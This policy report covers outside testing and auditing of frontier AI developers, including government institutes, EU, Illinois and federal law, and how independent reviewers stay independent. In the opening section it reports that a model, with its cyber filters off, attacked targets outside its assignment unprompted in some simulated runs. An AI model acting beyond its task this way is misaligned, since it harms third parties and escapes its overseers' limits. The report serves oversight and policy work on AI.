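The British institute's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shows what voluntary access can achieve. OpenAI supplied the model before release and switched off its cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous hacking requests. The institute ran the model in a simulated network and recorded how often it attacked targets outside its assignment without being asked. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 percent of runs, compared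 with 6.3 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

Because the filters were off, these rates measure how the model tends to behave, not what an ordinary customer would encounter. The model's unfiltered behavior is more useful to know, since the company's own staff may run it without filters. Without OpenAI's cooperation, the institute could have tested only the public version, and some of its results would have reflected the filters instead of the model.

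The timing was less impressive, because the institute reported its results on September 28, more than three weeks after OpenAI began releasing Astra. Customers deciding whether to use the model during those weeks did not have the findings, though OpenAI may have had them much sooner.

Testing with fewer safeguards also puts a burden on the tester. An accident like the institute's own in July 2026 gives a developer a fair reason to tighten its terms. A developer that already wanted to tighten them could also use the accident as an excuse.

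### Access withdrawn and restored

In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that the institute had been one of only a handful of organizations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable before release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Three months later Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute first. The Financial Times reported that developers had never before withheld a major model from the institute until launch, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

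A White House request seems to explain the change. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, which summarizes reporting by Politico, reports that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to withhold their newest models from the British until the American government had tested them. An official said the government wanted to secure American systems first, and claimed that this had been its policy for every new frontier model. If that was the policy, it had not always prevented the institute from testing models before launch, since the institute had tested Astra.

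Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had made clear no organization outside the United States had Mythos 5.1. He added that the institute's "trusted relationships" still let it test models that were major advances. But those relationships were with the companies and could not protect the institute from a request by the companies' own government.

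On October 12 Narayan announced that the institute would have access to the latest models after all. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* describes this as an American reversal and a success for British lobbying. The institute was already testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that the announcement did not name all the models under evaluation. Narayan warned that a country using someone else's technology has "to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

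The American center has a different problem because it may be too close to the White House. In April 2026 its new director, Collin Burns, lost the job after four days. The Washington Post reported that White House officials were worried about his ties to Anthropic, where he had worked. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned within months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays an October report that three senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Two former officials told the Associated Press that by November the center's staff had been instructed to report informally to a White House office.

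Cairncross's office reportedly asked companies to withhold models from Britain, and it also refused to release the testing framework. The move could bring the center prominence and perhaps money, as its supporters argue, but a tester who reports to that office would find it awkward to publish a result that the White House wanted to keep quiet.

### Should the institutes have legal powers?

The case for voluntary testing rests on the access companies already give, which includes unreleased models with the safeguards removed. A company that feared punishment might answer only the exact question put to it. Agreements can also change faster than statutes, and NIST says it drafted its own to be flexible enough to respond to rapid advances in AI. Few people can do this work, and the AI Security Institute describes itself as designed "like a startup in the government", which presumably helps it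 recruit researchers who would not join a regulator. British ministers have defended the voluntary approach in practice, and the Trump administration has kept its own testing scheme voluntary.

Critics want access that does not depend on goodwill. In its November 2026 report, the House of Commons committee that oversees business and science listed the lack of statutory powers to access models among ten weaknesses in British safeguards. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* explains that the committee would give enforcement to a separate regulator and leave the institute to provide technical evidence. In the United States, five Democratic senators called for a statutory framework, complaining mainly that secret and unpredictable decisions hurt American companies and could drive customers to Chinese models. Amos Toh of the Brennan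 Center for Justice, a legal research and advocacy group, objects that treating model safety as a matter for national security officials sidelines consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

OpenAI has itself urged policymakers to give the American center more money and support. OpenAI and Anthropic have both complained that the British and American tests are not standardized, according to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*. Common standards would be easier to set by law or formal agreement than through a series of private deals.

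The events of 2026 favor the critics on access. Mythos 5.1 was the kind of model the British institute exists to test, and good relations did not secure access to it. But a British statute would not have guaranteed access either, because Anthropic could have obeyed its own government and kept the model out of Britain. The argument about candor is stronger, but it mostly concerns what happens after the institute receives a model. A law could require companies to deliver the model and allow a minimum testing period, while leaving further help to negotiation. The committee's proposal to separate the tester from the enforcer might also preserve some candor, though companies would know that a serious finding could reach the regulator.

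Legal powers would not remove political pressure. Even if an American center could issue subpoenas, the White House could still move or dismiss its staff, and the center might never issue one.

### How to recognize thin access in a published evaluation

A good report gives the first and last days of testing and identifies the version tested, so that readers can compare them with the release. Testing for less than a week, as the British institute did with Claude Sonnet 4.5, suggests limited access, and so does testing a version much older than the one released.

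The number of runs matters as well as the success rate, because 14 successes in 48 runs and 140 in 480 both come to 29.2 percent, but the second is a much firmer estimate. The computing allowance also matters. In the summer of 2026 the AI Security Institute showed that raising the usual caps on an AI agent's computing changes how capable the agent appears, which tasks it can solve and how fast the field seems to be advancing. If a report leaves out the cap, readers can't tell whether a model failed because it lacked the ability or ran out of computing time.

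A report should also list which safeguards were on during testing. If it does not, many refusals suggest that the testers never had a version of the model without safeguards.

Institutes sometimes publish no report when their access is very limited. Outsiders learned about Mythos 5.1 from journalists and a letter to a committee, so it helps to keep a list of major releases and check each one against the institutes' publications. If a release has no published report, a legislator has good reason to ask why. The developer may have refused access, but the institute may also have lacked time or kept the results private.

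A short report from a government tester is harder to interpret than a short one from METR, because the developer may have provided little, or the testers may have seen a great deal and put the findings in a classified version. The institutes could make clear which happened by including a notice like the one in GAO's public reports and separately listing anything the developer declined to provide.

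## Making outside review of AI developers a legal duty

In December 2026 a developer could still refuse to show an unreleased model to METR or to the British and American institutes, but legislators had begun to make outside review mandatory. The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission demand information and access to models. Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, and a bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would go further. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on September 29, also calls for outside auditors but creates no legal duty.

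The four texts differ in who has to open up, to whom, and what a refusal costs:

| | EU AI Act | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act (bill) | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must open up | Companies with general-purpose models on the EU market; extra duties normally start above 10²⁵ training operations | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with revenue over $500 million in the previous year | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, with at least $1 billion in AI spending and over $50 million in revenue in three years | Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, by promise |
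| To whom | The Commission and experts it appoints | An auditor the developer hires | An auditor the developer hires and, for the largest developers, a federally licensed verifier | An outside auditor or evaluator |
| Cost of refusal | Up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one | Up to $1 million per violation per day | None |
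| Who enforces | The Commission, subject to review by the EU's top court | The state attorney general | The U.S. attorney general and participating state attorneys general | Nobody |

Operations are the individual calculations a computer performs in training, so the thresholds roughly measure how much computing went into a model.

### The European Commission's powers

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks. Developers' duties for new models began on August 2, 2025, and a year later the European Commission gained the power to enforce them through its AI Office.

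Article 91 lets the Commission request the documents a developer must keep about a model's training and testing, along with anything else it needs to check compliance. The request must state a purpose, a legal basis and a deadline. If the developer's answers are insufficient, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model. The office may also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, especially after an alert from the EU's scientific panel of independent experts. Systemic risk is the act's term for the large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause. The Commission can then ask for access through an interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". That wording probably covers access to activations and fine-tuning, which evaluators have struggled to get by contract, but it does not mention them.

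The Commission may appoint experts to carry out the evaluation. They must have the right expertise and be independent of AI developers. If METR or Apollo qualified, either could be appointed to do much of what it now does under contract, and the developer would not choose the evaluator or approve its questions.

These powers are for cases where something seems wrong or the paperwork leaves a gap, not for regular inspections. Before using them, the AI Office must consult a board of the member states. The act applies mainly to models on the EU market, so it may not cover a model that a company uses only internally. A developer can avoid the duties for a model by keeping it out of Europe.

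Under Article 78, the Commission, its experts and everyone else who helps apply the act must protect trade secrets, including source code. Officials may request only data that is strictly necessary, and must secure it against hackers and delete it when they no longer need it. The article makes an exception for disclosures that EU trade secrets law permits, such as revealing wrongdoing to protect the public interest. It doesn't require the Commission to publish what an evaluation finds.

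#### The Code of Practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which experts drafted for the Commission in 2025, provides for regular outside testing. Signing is voluntary, but a company that signs can use the code to show that it complies with the AI Act. Meta declined to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

Under that chapter, companies promise to have qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models for systemic risks, with two exceptions. They may skip the outside test if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been assessed, or if they cannot find a qualified evaluator despite an early search, such as a public call lasting 20 business days. In the second case, they must take the extra uncertainty into account. A company that uses no outside evaluator must justify this in its report to the AI Office.

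After release, signatories promise to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including its chain of thought and a version with the fewest safeguards. The first exception also applies here. Companies could use the second as an excuse while few organizations can do this work, so the AI Office should ask which evaluators a company approached and what terms it offered.

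By early December 2026, the Commission had held its enforcement powers for only four months, little time for a disputed case to reach a decision. Outsiders may also miss early uses of these powers, because the act does not require the Commission to announce evaluations or requests for information. Until the Commission publishes a decision against a developer that refused access, outsiders will not know how readily it threatens fines.

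### Yearly audits in Illinois

Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the audits start a year later. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls the act the first American law to mandate outside audits of large AI developers. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also require developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but neither requires an audit, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

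A framework is the company's own written plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. According to LegiScan's summary, *IL SB0315* (2026), the Illinois law requires the plan to cover subjects including cybersecurity, outside evaluations and the company's internal use of its models. The auditor checks whether the company follows its plan, whether its internal controls work and whether there are material gaps.

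The company still writes the promises that the auditor checks. If its framework requires staff to test a model for hacking ability before each release, the auditor can ask for the dates and results. If staff only have to test "where appropriate", the auditor can do little more than confirm that somebody considered whether to test.

Within 30 days, the company must publish a summary and a redacted report, and send the report to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency, according to Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments. Carahsoft adds that the auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer. The copies regulators receive are also redacted, according to MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI*. Illinois officials may therefore start with less information than EPA does, since a chemical company must give EPA the full text as well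 as the public version.

The act also protects employees who raise safety concerns and creates confidential channels for them. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes a smaller duty that starts before the audits do. When a large developer releases a new model, it must publicly disclose to what extent outside evaluators took part in assessing the model's catastrophic risks, even if none did.

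### California prepares the auditors

On September 9, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two California bills on AI auditing. According to CIO Dive, SB 813 sets out how independent verification organizations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. The framework CIO Dive describes does not require developers to commission an audit.

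Jerry McNerney, the state senator who wrote SB 813, argued that California had to lead because Washington was "unable or unwilling" to, according to his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. The two laws may matter most outside California. A developer that needs an auditor for Illinois in 2028 could look for one in California's registry, and a regulator could ask why it had picked one that wasn't listed. But being listed would not show how much a particular developer let the auditor see.

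### What the FRONTIER Act would add

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. The bill would require two kinds of review (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The first is a yearly audit of whether a large developer follows its own framework. This resembles the Illinois audit, except that a new under secretary of commerce would set minimum requirements for the frameworks.

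The second kind applies only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. They would have to retain a licensed independent verification organization, or verifier, to judge whether their safeguards are good enough. Under the bill, safeguards are good enough if they reduce catastrophic risk until a model's expected benefits outweigh it. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack by a model acting without human oversight, causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Unlike the EU act, the bill explicitly covers models that a company uses only internally.

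The review would work as follows:

1. The developer gives the verifier timely access to unredacted records, systems and staff. The verifier's report must describe any important limit on that access.
2. At least every six months, the verifier sends its report to the under secretary and the developer at the same time.
3. The developer has 14 days to tell the verifier what it will fix, and the verifier has seven days to judge whether the plan is adequate.
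4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and tells the under secretary about the main findings and the verifier's opinion of its plan.

The second step addresses a problem in METR's contracts, under which OpenAI saw six drafts of the report on the Hugging Face attack before the public saw any of it. The bill would give an official the formal report at the same time as the developer, though a verifier could still show the developer an informal draft first.

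A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have to notify the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final order after 90, unless the secretary made a new finding. Disobeying an order could cost $10 million per violation per day. Evaluators working under an NDA have no comparable way to stop work on a dangerous model or its use.

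The developer could redact a verifier's report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, its methods of preventing risks, public safety, national security or personal privacy, but would have to describe and justify each cut. The under secretary or an attorney general could challenge a redaction as too broad, and the under secretary would have 30 days to rule on it, after reading the full text if necessary. The verifier would have no express right to challenge a redaction or, as METR can at Anthropic, to argue publicly that one is unjustified, though lawmakers could easily add such a right.

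#### Where the bill stands

The House referred the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced, and as of September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no later action. In November, Democrats won majorities in both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was by then reworking the bill and might proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Her version would add audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. The present Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will have to be reintroduced.

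The main dispute is over state law. The July version would stop states from imposing new substantive duties on developers in three areas, including third-party auditing. Trahan's office named Illinois's SB 315 as one of the laws the clause targeted, so Congress could have displaced the Illinois audits before the first one took place. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that Trahan's outline of November 19 would keep stronger state laws and displace only weaker ones.

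Matt Schruers, who heads a technology industry association, told a panel on December 1 that companies need one consistent national approach (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center answered that Congress should match the strongest state protections. Schruers has a practical point about audits, since several states could make the same scarce experts repeat the same work. Congress could avoid this by letting one thorough audit satisfy every state.

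### A promise without a penalty

The White House Accord commits each signatory to four layers of control. The company monitors its models, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outsider also assesses it, and a committee of independent directors receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the clause on outside assessment, under which companies work "with an independent external auditor or evaluator".

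The clause sets no minimum access, no schedule and no duty to publish. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord names no common auditor or testing method and leaves the companies to develop standards among themselves. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that the Accord does not define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with reviews of very different quality. Desai's company sells AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules, but the Accord does leave these points undefined. OpenAI's four embedded assessments, which it says support its commitments under the Accord, already differ widely in access.

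Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the Accord is voluntary. It gives no agency the power to inspect or punish signatories. Consumer protection law might apply to a company that lied about having an audit, but that would not make the Accord's promises legally binding. According to the Accord's text, it may make sense to put its steps into law later. A legislator could start by asking each signatory to name its outside auditor and publish the contract.

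### Does voluntary access end when it hurts?

Supporters of a legal duty argue that a company will cooperate with outside reviewers until they find something that would cost it money. The voluntary arrangements leave room for this. Companies could quietly leave METR's early 2026 pilot, and Transluce's published terms do not cover an early end to its work. No public evidence shows that a developer has withdrawn to hide a finding, but these arrangements would make it hard to detect if one did.

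A law helps only if refusing review is worse for the company than complying. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the EU's maximum fine would be $1.5 billion. Under the FRONTIER Act, a single violation that lasted a year could cost $365 million. A $3 million penalty in Illinois would equal about half an hour of that company's revenue. The company might rather pay that than reveal a serious flaw, although it would also have to explain publicly why it had no audit.

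The nuclear safety board shows that even a clear statute may fail if nobody enforces it. The AI laws are stronger because they attach fines to a refusal, but an official still has to seek them. In Illinois, only the attorney general can. The FRONTIER Act would let both the U.S. attorney general and state attorneys general sue, which would help if a federal administration were friendly with a developer. But the state's case would have to pause if the U.S. attorney general later sued over the same violation, so an administration could take over a case and then pursue it slowly.

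### The objections to mandatory audits

Some companies object to any strict system of outside review. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that industry pushed back against the "aggressive auditing regime" and data-sharing rules in an earlier draft of the federal bill. Critics also predict that mandatory audits will become a formality, protect weak auditors from competition and put secrets at risk.

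#### Box-ticking

This criticism fits Illinois best, because a company can pass an audit there by keeping modest promises, and may even have a reason to make its framework vaguer before 2028. Still, checking whether a company did what it claims has some value, since a careful compliance auditor might catch an error like the missing survey answer that Anthropic counted as a no.

This criticism applies less to the EU's powers, since the Commission's experts can test the model as well as read about it. The FRONTIER Act has the opposite problem, because its standard requires so much judgment that two honest verifiers could disagree about the same model if they expected different amounts of benefit from it. The under secretary would need to explain which benefits count and how to weigh them against a small chance of many deaths.

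#### Weak auditors

Few organizations can now assess a frontier developer, and a legal deadline could push companies to hire whoever is available. Under the FRONTIER Act, which partly addresses this problem, the largest developers would not have to retain a verifier until a year after the government had licensed one with capacity for the work. GAO would also report annually on how many verifiers existed and how independent they were.

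The bill gives verifiers mixed incentives. The under secretary would have to revoke a verifier's license if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had reported the weakness, recommended adequate repairs and seen the developer fail to make them. This gives a verifier a strong reason to report problems. But the bill protects verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Victims could sue only for death or serious physical injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence of willful misconduct. Without some protection, perhaps nobody would take the job, since a single claim could bankrupt a small nonprofit. But immunity this broad would also cover gross carelessness, and the developer would still choose and pay its verifier. Congress could remove the protection for recklessness while keeping it for honest mistakes.

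#### Secrets

Every auditor and regulator with a copy of a training method is another target for thieves. To reduce this risk, the EU act limits what officials may collect. The FRONTIER Act would let a developer keep the most sensitive records on its own premises, and would exempt verifiers' reports and supporting material from the federal Freedom of Information Act once they reached the under secretary.

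That exemption covers the verifiers' reports but not the yearly compliance audits, which would depend on the ordinary protection for trade secrets. It also does not mention state public-records laws, although state attorneys general could sign up to receive the verifiers' reports. Under one clause, they would receive redacted copies, but another could be read as entitling them to the full reports. Companies have good reason to want this clarified before the bill passes.

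In other places the bill protects secrets in ways that weaken the review. A developer could forbid the yearly auditor to take notes or to copy or remove documents. Similar limits frustrated Senator Rockefeller in 2003. An auditor without notes would struggle to defend a finding that the company disputed. The bill requires restrictions on licensed verifiers to be "narrowly tailored", and it requires the verifiers' reports to describe any important limits on access. Both rules should apply to the yearly audit too.

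## Keeping reviewers independent of the people they review

Under the Illinois law and the proposed FRONTIER Act, an AI developer chooses and pays its auditor. Even a reviewer who owns no shares in the host may depend on the host for facts, permission to publish or the next contract.

Independence is easier to judge in parts, which readers can check against a statute, a contract or a disclosure:

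| Part | What to check | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Who picks the reviewer, and whether the host can block a choice | The host turns candidates down without giving reasons |
| Removal | Who can end the work, and on what grounds | The host can end it at any time |
| Payment | Who pays, including in free services | The host supplies a large share of the reviewer's income |
| Questions | Who writes the scope, and who can widen it | No question concerns the host's managers |
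| Experts and sources | Whether the reviewer has its own specialists, and evidence the host did not select | Every important fact comes from the host's briefings |
| Publication | Who can cut, delay or stop the report | The host approves the whole text |
| Future work | What the reviewer and its staff hope to get from the host later | The host is also a customer, a possible buyer or a likely employer |

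Few reviewers do well on every part. JASON, for example, chose its own members but nearly closed when it lost its contract.

### The Comptroller General

The Comptroller General, who heads GAO, is unusually hard to remove. The president cannot do it alone, because removal requires either impeachment or a joint resolution of Congress, which must follow a hearing and rest on grounds such as neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Comptroller General serves a single 15-year term, so nobody can offer reappointment as a reward. When the post falls vacant, a commission of congressional leaders recommends at least three people, the president nominates someone and the Senate votes.

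This protection limits what GAO can do. In *Bowsher v. Synar*, a 1986 case about automatic budget cuts, the Supreme Court held that an official whom Congress can remove may not exercise executive power. On that reasoning, Congress could not let the Comptroller General give orders to the agencies GAO audits without giving up its power to remove that official.

A fixed term also ends even if no one has chosen a successor. Gene Dodaro's term ended in December 2025, and Orice Williams Brown signed GAO's letter to the energy secretary of July 2, 2026, as acting Comptroller General. The previous vacancy lasted from March 2008 to December 2010. The law lets a departing Comptroller General designate an acting head, so the president cannot install one. But an acting head can lose the job as soon as the president and the Senate agree on someone else, and one who wants to keep it needs a nomination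 from the president, whose agencies GAO audits.

Congress also controls GAO's budget. In 2025, while GAO was finding that the administration had unlawfully withheld funds, a House committee proposed cutting GAO's budget by about half. The final law kept it roughly level. An auditor facing such a cut could reasonably wonder whether the committee meant it as punishment, though the timing doesn't prove that.

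### Inspectors general inside secret agencies

An inspector general audits and investigates an agency from within. Congress gave the CIA an inspector general with statutory protection in 1989, after the Iran-Contra affair. The president appoints the inspector general, subject to Senate confirmation. Only the president can remove the inspector general, and must first tell the intelligence committees why.

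Unlike outsiders, an inspector general starts with cleared staff and a legal right to the agency's records. But the CIA's director may forbid an investigation in order to protect vital national security interests. The director must then send the intelligence committees the reasons within seven days.

An organization under review can also investigate its reviewer. In 2004 the CIA's inspector general, John Helgerson, completed a critical review of the agency's interrogation program. In 2007 the director, Michael Hayden, ordered an inquiry into the work of Helgerson's office. Helgerson later accepted new controls, including an ombudsman to hear complaints from CIA employees. Some of those complaints may have been fair, but an inspector general who expects the director to investigate him after a harsh report has a reason to write a milder one.

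In 2022 Congress strengthened the general law on inspectors general by requiring the president to give Congress 30 days' notice before removing one, with detailed reasons specific to the case. On January 24, 2025, the White House dismissed about 17 inspectors general by email with immediate effect, citing "changing priorities". They included those at the Defense and Energy Departments, which run some of the government's most secret programs.

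Eight of the removed inspectors general sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes ruled that the removals had broken the law but declined to reinstate the plaintiffs, partly because the president could give proper notice and dismiss them again 30 days later. The notice requirement gives Congress time to object and makes the president state a reason, but it does not guarantee that an inspector general who wins in court will keep the job.

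### The privacy board

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviews how counterterrorism programs affect Americans' rights, and its members can read classified records. Congress created it in 2004 as part of the White House. In 2007 one member, Lanny Davis, resigned after White House officials made more than 200 changes to the board's first report. Congress then rebuilt it as a separate agency with five members. They serve six-year terms, and no more than three may belong to the same party.

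The new board used its independence in 2014, when a majority concluded that the NSA's bulk collection of telephone records lacked an adequate legal basis and should end.

The 2007 law did not specify when the president could remove a member. In January 2025 President Trump removed the three Democratic members. One seat was already empty, so only one member, a Republican, remained. This left the board short of the three members it needs for a quorum, with much the same effect as the departure that later left the nuclear safety board unable to issue recommendations.

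Two of the removed members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. In May 2025 Judge Reggie Walton ruled in their favor, reasoning that Congress could not have meant an oversight board to serve at the pleasure of the official it oversees. An appeals court suspended his order that summer and later ruled for the government, declining to add a protection from removal that Congress had not written into the statute.

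A legislature creating such a body should therefore state the grounds for removing its members, though this may not be enough, because since 2020 the Supreme Court has narrowed Congress's power to protect executive officials from dismissal. GAO avoids this problem partly because it belongs to the legislative branch. An easier precaution is to let members stay until their successors take office, and to let a body without a quorum continue reviews it has already begun.

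### METR's donors and its free computing

No law protects an AI evaluator from losing its access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that experts worry about companies choosing their own reviewers. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a lopsided relationship in which evaluators work without uniform rules and may have conflicts of interest.

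METR has gone further than most evaluators in refusing money. It reports that it is funded by donations and discloses any conflict of interest it cannot remove. Its donation page states that it cannot accept gifts from employees of frontier AI companies, or gifts made at their direction. This rule seems to have become stricter, since METR's founder, Beth Barnes, had earlier written in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to donations from such employees if they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding.

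METR does accept free use of the companies' models. Barnes listed this among the incentives to which METR is "definitely not immune", and the amounts can be large. OpenAI supplied roughly $400,000 of use for the Hugging Face inquiry. METR cannot spend free use on salaries or rent, as it could a fee, but an evaluator that has built its research around a company's free computing would find it expensive to lose. Evaluators could reduce the problem by publishing the value of what they receive from each company, and donors could pay for the computing in the most sensitive cases.

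David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, is among critics who question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR answers that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, but this doesn't address the personal ties. Barnes worked at OpenAI and DeepMind before she founded METR, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* Barring everyone who has worked at an AI company would exclude many of the people who know how these companies work, so it is probably better to have reviewers disclose their past jobs and recuse themselves from reviews of a recent employer.

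METR has also tried to separate the team working inside Anthropic from the rest of its staff. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work. This protects Anthropic's secrets, and it could also protect the reviewers' judgment if METR did not let colleagues who want Anthropic's help with other projects edit the team's findings.

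A company can still influence the text of a review it didn't pay for. METR was not paid to assess whether Claude Opus 5.5 could speed up AI research, but Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final version.

### Anthropic, Accenture and a shared business

On September 18, 2026, Anthropic named Accenture's AI business, Faculty, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years, and Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work.

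Accenture, Faculty's parent company, was already a business partner of Anthropic. In December 2025 Anthropic announced the Accenture Anthropic Business Group, which helps Accenture's clients adopt Claude. A report from Faculty that Claude was dangerous could hurt that group's sales.

The announcement coincided with a public letter from more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, who asked for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". As a minimum, they wanted evaluators that:

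- no frontier AI company owns or governs;
- have no other significant commercial business with those companies;
- accept no payment or reward that depends on their findings.

On a plain reading, Accenture does not meet the second condition. The letter's minimum requirements do not rule out ordinary fees from a developer, so Anthropic's direct payments would meet them if the payments did not depend on the result.

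Anthropic answers that the work is too urgent to wait for a better source of money, but that in the long term "funding should come from pooled or government sources". According to Clubic, the company also said in October that it wants evaluators, among other things, to hold no shares in it and not to depend on it financially or operationally. Faculty's arrangement does not seem to satisfy that, at least while Anthropic pays for the work.

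Accenture's size counts somewhat in its favor. It earns tens of billions of dollars a year and could survive losing one client, while a small evaluator might not. But the managers who run the joint business have their own targets to meet and may care a great deal about Anthropic's goodwill.

Financial auditing offers a close precedent. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding its debts. In 2002 Congress barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the public companies they audit. Accenture and Anthropic could follow that rule by moving the evaluation to a firm outside the partnership. A weaker step would be to give Faculty's evaluators separate managers and pay, and to publish how much the joint business earns.

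### Goodfire and the offer it declined

The prospect of future work with a company could compromise a reviewer's independence. This concern applies to Goodfire, which OpenAI chose as an embedded assessor in November 2026. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI 'Thinks'* reports that OpenAI's leaders, including Sam Altman, spoke with Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, while OpenAI was trying to understand its security breaches.

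A Chinese summary of that report, IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, adds that an OpenAI executive had proposed either buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion or making some other commercial arrangement. Investors had valued Goodfire at $1.25 billion in February. Its managers declined the purchase because they thought staying independent and selling to several AI developers might be worth more.

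Mowshowitz leaves readers to draw their own conclusions about Goodfire's motives. The refusal shows that Goodfire was willing to give up a very large sum to stay outside OpenAI. But its stated reason implies that the developers are its customers, and wanting to sell them tools gives it an incentive not to embarrass any of them. It could also receive another offer later. Anthropic, OpenAI's rival, invested $1 million in Goodfire in 2025. The stake is small, but Goodfire should mention it in any report on OpenAI.

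An evaluator in this position could promise in its contract not to sell itself to the host or accept investment from it for a few years after the report.

#### Working for two companies at once

The developers worry about a different conflict, in which evaluators carry secrets to a competitor. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, the measures under discussion in October included having company employees observe embedded teams and barring embedded evaluators from working at another company at the same time.

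A ban on the individual researcher seems reasonable, but extending it to the whole organization would make the evaluator dependent on a single host and make companies harder to compare. METR's walled-off team gives Anthropic much of the same protection while leaving METR free to work elsewhere. Having employees watch the evaluators would discourage staff from talking to them, so an access log is a better way to find out who opened which files.

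### The experiment on environmental auditors in Gujarat

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, provides the best evidence that the way auditors are chosen and paid changes what they report. The evidence comes from factories in western India.

The state of Gujarat already required factories with a high potential for pollution to hire private environmental auditors. The auditors visited during the year, measured emissions to air and water, and sent a report to the state's pollution regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. A factory that disliked an honest report could hire someone else the following year, so auditors competed partly on leniency.

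The researchers worked with the regulator for two years, 2009 and 2010, on 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose 233 for a new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system changed four things:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fee fixed in advance, so the factory had no say over the payment.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made back-checks, returning to some factories soon after the audit to take the same measurements again.
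4. In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the back-checks earned more.

#### False reports

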